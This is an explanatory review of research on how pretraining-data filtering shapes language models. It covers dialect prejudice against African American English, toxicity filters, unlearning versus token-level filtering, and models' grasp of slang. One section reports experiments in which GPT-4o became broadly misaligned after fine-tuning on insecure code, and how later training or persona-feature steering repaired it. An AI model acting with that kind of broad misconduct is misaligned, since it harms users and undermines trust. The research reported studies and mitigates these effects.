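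Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias directly by fine-tuning Llama to give each AAE tweet the scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half the traits and widened for others. The results were mixed when it compared tweets. The paper gives conflicting lists of the traits that improved, so the safest reading is that the correction partly worked.

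Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten open-weight models describe a possible tenant, neighbour or flatmate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after a message in African American English (AAE) than after the same message in standard English (average q = 0.154). All ten models showed the bias for flatmates, and nine did for neighbours. But the effects were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. "Dirty" and "clean" both became more likely for flatmates who used AAE, so some of the shift isn't a coherent stereotype.

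Two less detailed papers report similar findings. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found implicit stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested only 15 sentence pairs. It found that models, especially Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, inferred little education and a working-class background from AAE but gave more cautious answers about the standard version. None of these retests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

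Models' unfamiliarity with a variety of English might explain part of their prejudice against its speakers, but the evidence is mixed. Abdullah and Orji found that the models predicted AAE much less well than American standard English, with an average perplexity of 243 compared with 71. Nigerian Pidgin, which the models also judged harshly, had a perplexity of 195. Nigerian Standard English had the lowest, at 46, and drew fewer negative adjectives than American standard English. Four varieties are too few to establish a cause, however. In Hofmann's study, larger models predicted AAE better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, which is evidence against this explanation.

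### What a few hundred good examples can repair

Later training can also correct misalignment quickly and effectively. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% after a similar amount of training.

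On a broader set of questions, every kind of misconduct declined, but some remained above their original level after the longer training. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the spread of misconduct, while examples from the same field come closer to reversing the original training.

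In tests on mixed data, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model's measured misalignment was still zero. An internal change can therefore come before any visible one, which is a reason not to rely on a clean score alone. However, an active feature doesn't prove that a model will misbehave.

Steering can produce a similar repair without any training. Vetter and colleagues weakened one persona feature in their misaligned Gemma 2 models and reduced misconduct to about 1%, whether the harmful training had been in medicine, law or security. Strengthening features that the harmful training had suppressed, such as one for the assistant's role, worked about as well. These repairs only suppress the misconduct, because the weights stay the same and the correction lasts only as long as the steering does. The features that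 caused the most misconduct were not always the best ones to suppress, so developers would have to test them one by one.

The speed of the repair makes sense if GPT-4o kept its usual persona throughout and the bad examples only made another one more likely. A few good examples could then make the usual persona more likely again, and a few bad ones could undo that. The experiment is encouraging about accidents in fine-tuning, but it is much weaker evidence about habits from pretraining, which come from vastly more text. Even a little extra pretraining can be harder to reverse. The Llama model trained on junk tweets did not fully recover, even after training on much more instruction data than junk.

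### What filtering does that later training does not

The clearest advantage of filtering is that a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. They used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either excluded those tokens from the model's prediction targets or replaced them with a blank. They trained other models on text with whole medical documents removed.

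To measure the effect, they asked how much computing power an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

For the largest models, replacing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than before in biology, but about the same in other subjects. The benefit grew with model size.

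Rathi and Radford then compared the filtered models with an ordinary model that had gone through "unlearning", a form of later training meant to erase a subject. At first the unlearned model was much worse at medical text than the filtered ones. But when the researchers trained all of them on medical text again, its loss dropped almost immediately, as one would expect if unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. At the largest size, it caught up with an ordinary model using about a thirteenth as much text as the model with blanked-out tokens, and about two thirds as much as the model trained without medical documents. Removing whole documents was therefore only slightly more durable than unlearning, while removing individual tokens was far more durable than either.

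*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering had the same advantage for dangerous biology in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford put the filtered model's resistance to retraining at about ten times that of the best safeguards added after pretraining. But a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user or a search tool supplies it in the prompt, and *Deep Ignorance* found that later safeguards protected better in that situation.

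Filtering may make a model harder to control, because a model that knows little about a subject may not recognise when to avoid it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

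Filtering can also change a model's disposition, but the evidence is weaker. *Alignment Pretraining* varied the text about AI in models' pretraining data. Post-training reduced the resulting differences between models but didn't remove them. However, the larger benefit came from added examples of good behaviour, which filtering can't provide, and even those gave little protection against later training on harmful advice.

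### Why tone is harder to remove than knowledge

These results seem to conflict with the finding that models pretrained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford explain the difference by what each task requires. A model with no medical training can refuse medical questions by recognising only that the words are unfamiliar, and the filtered models were in fact poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the same words occur in harmless text. A model that has read about rubbish collection and pigs knows the words for several insults, and it has to judge from context whether someone is using them as insults.

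This is also why filtering works less well on tone. Precise facts come from a small set of documents, as *Deep Ignorance* points out, but an insult needs only a target and an unflattering word, and novels, news reports and dictionaries all provide these. That would help explain why, even with Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, the model often continued toxic prompts with toxic text.

A filter is also more likely to remove every document containing a piece of knowledge than every document containing insults, when far fewer documents contain the knowledge. Suppose that 20 documents explain a certain procedure, that 20 million contain insults, and that a filter catches 95% of each. On average, one document about the procedure survives, and there is a 36% chance that none does. About a million documents with insults remain for the model to learn from.

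Prejudice against AAE is more like tone than knowledge. No small set of documents teaches it, although Hofmann and colleagues mention parodies of Black speech as an extreme example. A model could also learn it from web text where AAE appears in crime reports or stereotyped fiction, and each of those documents may pass a toxicity filter. Removing AAE from the training data wouldn't help, because users will still write in it. A developer would have to train the model on AAE in ordinary and respected settings, or train it to judge AAE and standard English alike. Kondapally and colleagues tried the second in one small model, with mixed results, and no study covered here has tried the first during pretraining.

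## What a model loses when informal text is left out

In the most thorough experiment so far, filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made a model slightly worse at recognising abuse and answering questions. Leaving out forum discussion does not seem to lower scores on the standard benchmarks and may even raise them, but those benchmarks do not test conversation or slang. Models interpret established slang well in context but recognise few words coined shortly before their training data ends. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that gap in vocabulary comes from filtering.

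### Toxicity filters at five thresholds

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one aspect of the training text at a time, such as its age, sources or filtering. For the toxicity experiments, they started from C4 without its usual blocklist and removed documents with Perspective API toxicity scores above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

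The researchers measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts and with prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure how well each model detected toxicity, they fine-tuned it on texts labelled for hatefulness or offensiveness and tested it on new ones. They also ran dozens of question-answering tests. The table shows average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Detecting toxicity | Question answering |
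|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, with much smaller losses in the other two columns. The share of non-toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. C4's blocklist was less efficient than the classifier. It removed 21% of the text to cut toxic output by 25.6%, while the classifier made nearly the same cut by removing 14%.

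Most of the loss in detection came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful posts designed to be hard to detect. Longpre and colleagues scored detection by how reliably a model ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, which consists largely of subtle and implied insults to minorities. After fine-tuning, a model trained on little open abuse could still recognise this kind of veiled prejudice.

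The smaller changes may be partly noise. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single detection test. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one score, because detection declined steadily as the filter became stricter, both on C4 and on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that range from medical papers to chat logs.

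Having less training text could also explain some of the damage, since the strictest filter discarded 39% of the text and the researchers did not test removing an equal amount at random. It can't explain all of the damage, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and improved both detection and question answering.

The thresholds do not carry over to other studies. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of the text with a threshold of 0.5, whereas Welbl and colleagues had found that only 0.6% of C4's documents score that high. The figures differ partly because Longpre and colleagues left out the blocklist, which would have removed many high-scoring documents, and partly because those documents are much longer than average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. Perspective may also have changed between the two studies. A developer who copied a threshold from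 either paper could end up with a much harsher or milder filter than intended.

### Quality filters and sources

Filtering for quality had nearly the opposite effect. Longpre and colleagues used the classifier Google built for its PaLM model, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Its mildest setting removed 9% of C4 and improved question answering by 2.5%, and removing more than half of the text still improved it by 0.7%. Toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters can raise the proportion of harmful sentences in a corpus.

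Books probably account for some of the rise in toxic output. In the Pile, they had high predicted quality but also the most profanity and sexual content. However, removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, so books don't fully explain the rise.

In another set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Removing books, Common Crawl pages or pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered both the model's toxic output and its ability to detect toxicity. Removing the "social" sources changed both by less than half a percent, and question answering by about as little. This is weak evidence that models can do without ordinary forum text, because the social sources made up only 1.2% of the training text and included film subtitles, office emails, technical chat logs and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

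Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards. Later evidence on recognition is mixed. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on 4chan posts slightly improved toxicity detection. Most of Prabhumoye and colleagues' models did no worse when trained on filtered data with other text added to replace what was removed, so having less text may partly explain the losses Longpre and colleagues found.

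Longpre and colleagues suspected that their results would also hold for models that judge posts from a prompt alone, as many newer moderation systems do, but they did not test this. The loss from filtering could be greater for these models, because they lack the fine-tuning that can teach a model about insults left out of pretraining.

### Models trained on one register

Myntti and colleagues studied how much each register contributes to a model's ability. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens of web text from a single category. The 12 categories were nine main registers, two narrower ones (news and description) and pages that both instruct and inform. They tested each model on nine multiple-choice exams covering subjects such as school science, general knowledge, physical common sense and social situations.

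The model trained on the unfiltered mixture beat every model trained on one main register. Only the model trained on pages that both instruct and inform did better. Descriptions and how-to guides came next, and opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, ranked fourth of the 12. Forum discussion, speech and news were clearly lower, and advertising, machine-translated text and lyrics were at the bottom.

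The researchers then trained models on equal parts of several categories of text. Adding opinion to instructions and descriptions raised the average score a lot, enough to beat a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative text lowered it slightly, and adding either forum discussion or speech lowered it significantly.

These results are a problem for both sides of the argument over informal text. A developer who equates quality with formal, edited prose would have kept the news, dropped the opinion blogs and got a worse model. But forums lowered the average, and anyone who wants to keep them for the sake of ability has to explain why.

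One possible explanation is dilution. Every mixture had the same total length, so adding forum discussion as a sixth ingredient cut the share of each of the others from 20% to about 17%. Myntti and colleagues accept that the forum text may have been harmless, only less useful for these exams than the text it displaced. Forums also made up a larger share of that mixture than of the source web corpus, where they account for about 11%. The model trained on the mixture with forums still did better than one trained on the unfiltered web, so the experiment is not evidence that developers should remove forums altogether.

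### What exams leave out

A model tends to do well on tests that resemble the register it was trained on, so a different choice of tests would change the ranking. The how-to model beat almost all the others on physical common sense but was among the worst on general knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but barely better than guessing on the harder science questions. Even the weak news model improved on general knowledge, perhaps because newspapers cover politics, business and science.

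Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their exams put lyrics at a disadvantage, since none of the exams tests poetry. They put forum discussion at a disadvantage too. People in a thread tease each other, correct themselves and answer half-finished questions, and a science exam doesn't test whether a model has learned to follow this.

Developers use such exams to decide what to train on, as *Data Caricatures* points out. Suppose that removing forums raises the score on each of nine exams by one point and lowers the score on a slang test by 20. If a developer runs only the nine exams, the average rises by one point and the filter looks like an improvement. If the slang test is included as a tenth exam, the average falls by 1.1 points.

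### Understanding established slang

General-purpose models already interpret slang fairly well. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* cites a 2024 evaluation in which GPT-4 detected slang about as well as smaller models trained for the task.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) collected 1,024 sentences containing queer slang from Urban Dictionary and asked four models to define the terms. In some trials, the prompt contained only the term and a general request for a definition. In others, it also included the sentence and identified the term as queer slang. The researchers themselves read 200 of the definitions.

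| Model | What the model saw | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term only | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term, sentence and hint | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term only | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term, sentence and hint | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Many mistakes came from ambiguity. Without a sentence for context, models tended to give the everyday meaning of words such as "bear", which in gay slang is a type of man. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" when given only the word, but both could when given the sentence. Each figure comes from only 50 definitions. The better results came when models had both the sentence and the hint, so the table cannot show which helped more.

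The test is also easier than real conversation. Denitto and Savoldi discarded 327 vulgar or harmful examples and kept friendly and neutral ones, so a model never had to decide whether a term was an insult. Some otherwise good definitions left out information a moderator would need: that a word is reclaimed, that it can be harmful when an outsider uses it, or that it comes from Black or Latinx queer communities.

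The study also suggests that models can learn most slang vocabulary without memorising a slang dictionary, perhaps because the words are common elsewhere on the web. When asked to pick the original sentence from altered copies, Claude seemed to have memorised roughly 60% of the sampled Urban Dictionary examples, while the three open models had memorised at most 17%. Yet all four models scored almost the same when their definitions were automatically compared with reference definitions. Human readers judged Claude's answers somewhat better than Llama's, but the two models differ in many other ways.

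### Words newer than the training data

New words are much harder for models to define. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on recently coined Korean words. Given only the word, commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of those from before their training cutoff and 11.1% of those from after it. Adding an example sentence raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but the models still failed to correctly define two thirds of the newer words.

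In one multiple-choice task, models selected the right answer 85.9% of the time even for words they could not define. A developer who relied on that format could wrongly conclude that a model was up to date.

In one comparison, each model could define only 13% to 30% of the new words from the year its training data ended, regardless of its general ability. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a new word for years, so a corpus collected soon after the word appears contains few examples of it.

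Filtering could lengthen this delay. *KoNeoBench* (2026), another collection of Korean coinages, notes that many new words first appear in online communities and other informal settings. A model trained without those sources would not see a new word until journalists used it. KoNeoBench takes its words from online news because they are easier to verify there, so it leaves out coinages that never appeared in the news.

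Later training only partly makes up for old pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from particular years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same period as the test. They fell by about 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test. Pretraining age had a small effect on these tasks, but they did not test slang. A chatbot could also search the web for examples of an unfamiliar word, though finding the right ones is difficult.

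### Teenagers' slang and veiled insults

A model that moderates teenagers' chats has to interpret current slang and detect when it is used unkindly. *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language* (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on this, using 100 recent expressions from games, social media and videos. The models had serious difficulty detecting harassment disguised by the slang. The paper's author, Manisha Mehta, was about to start ninth grade when she presented it, according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*.

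Some of the failures were gaps in vocabulary. The models did not know that "ate that up" is praise or that "secure the bag" means to get the money. 404 Media attributes this to training data that had not caught up with the slang. Other failures would remain even if a model knew every word. YPulse's *Leading AI models are struggling to understand Gen Alpha slang* (2025) explains that "let him cook" can be encouragement or mockery. Only the rest of the conversation shows which is meant. A slang dictionary can supply the literal sense, but a model probably needs to read threads in which people mock each other to learn the mocking use.

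These models are now old, and newer ones may interpret all three expressions correctly. But teenagers will have adopted new slang since then, sometimes because adults do not understand it, so no single update of the training data can solve the problem.

None of these slang tests varied the models' training data. They show what models fail to understand, but the cause could be a filter, an early training cutoff or a lack of context. To test whether missing forum text is the cause, researchers would have to pretrain two models on text from the same dates, one with forum text and one with an equal amount of other text in its place, then give both the same post-training and the same slang test.

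A company could avoid part of the trade-off by training its moderation model on unfiltered text and its chatbot on filtered text. Longpre and colleagues similarly advise choosing a filter to suit the model's purpose. But a chatbot needs to recognise abuse too. A teenager may paste in a group chat and ask whether the others are laughing at him, and a model that reads "let him cook" only as encouragement will give him the wrong answer if they meant it sarcastically.

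### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

People who want a chatbot to understand their dialect do not necessarily want it to reply in that dialect. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, tested this with university students who had grown up around African American English (AAE) and used it often. They took 100 dialogues in which a chatbot played a role such as a doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium or strong AAE, and 12 students rated these versions and one in standard English.

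The standard version got the best ratings overall, with the largest lead for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Light and medium African American English caused little offence, but ratings fell as the dialect became stronger.

The raters may have been judging the imitation more than the dialect. The strongest versions respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn, and Finch and colleagues suspect that this made them seem exaggerated and offensive. The researchers had asked the models to write like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters remarked that most of the output sounded like a young man. The scarcity of African American English in training corpora may be part of the reason.

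The results for speech were different. Eight students compared spoken versions of the dialogues and rated an African American voice speaking standard English highest. They also rated that voice with light AAE above a standard voice on warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to talk to the chatbot, but again rated strong AAE poorly. The students therefore responded well to a chatbot that sounded more like them. However, they rated recorded dialogues and did not talk to the chatbots themselves, and a dozen students from one university cannot represent all speakers of AAE.

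*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes an earlier study of text chatbots for psychotherapy, in which users felt closer to a chatbot that shared their racial identity. African American participants had the strongest preference for a shared identity. That study varied the chatbot's identity, whereas Finch and colleagues varied how it wrote, so the two findings are compatible.

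A developer can therefore keep dialect in the training data without making the assistant imitate it. Someone who writes "She be working Saturdays" needs the model to understand the sentence, but may be happy with an answer in standard English. Other users, such as a novelist who needs two teenagers to argue convincingly, want informal writing. The students' ratings are a poor guide to that case because the students were judging how a doctor or teacher should talk to them, not how a character should sound.
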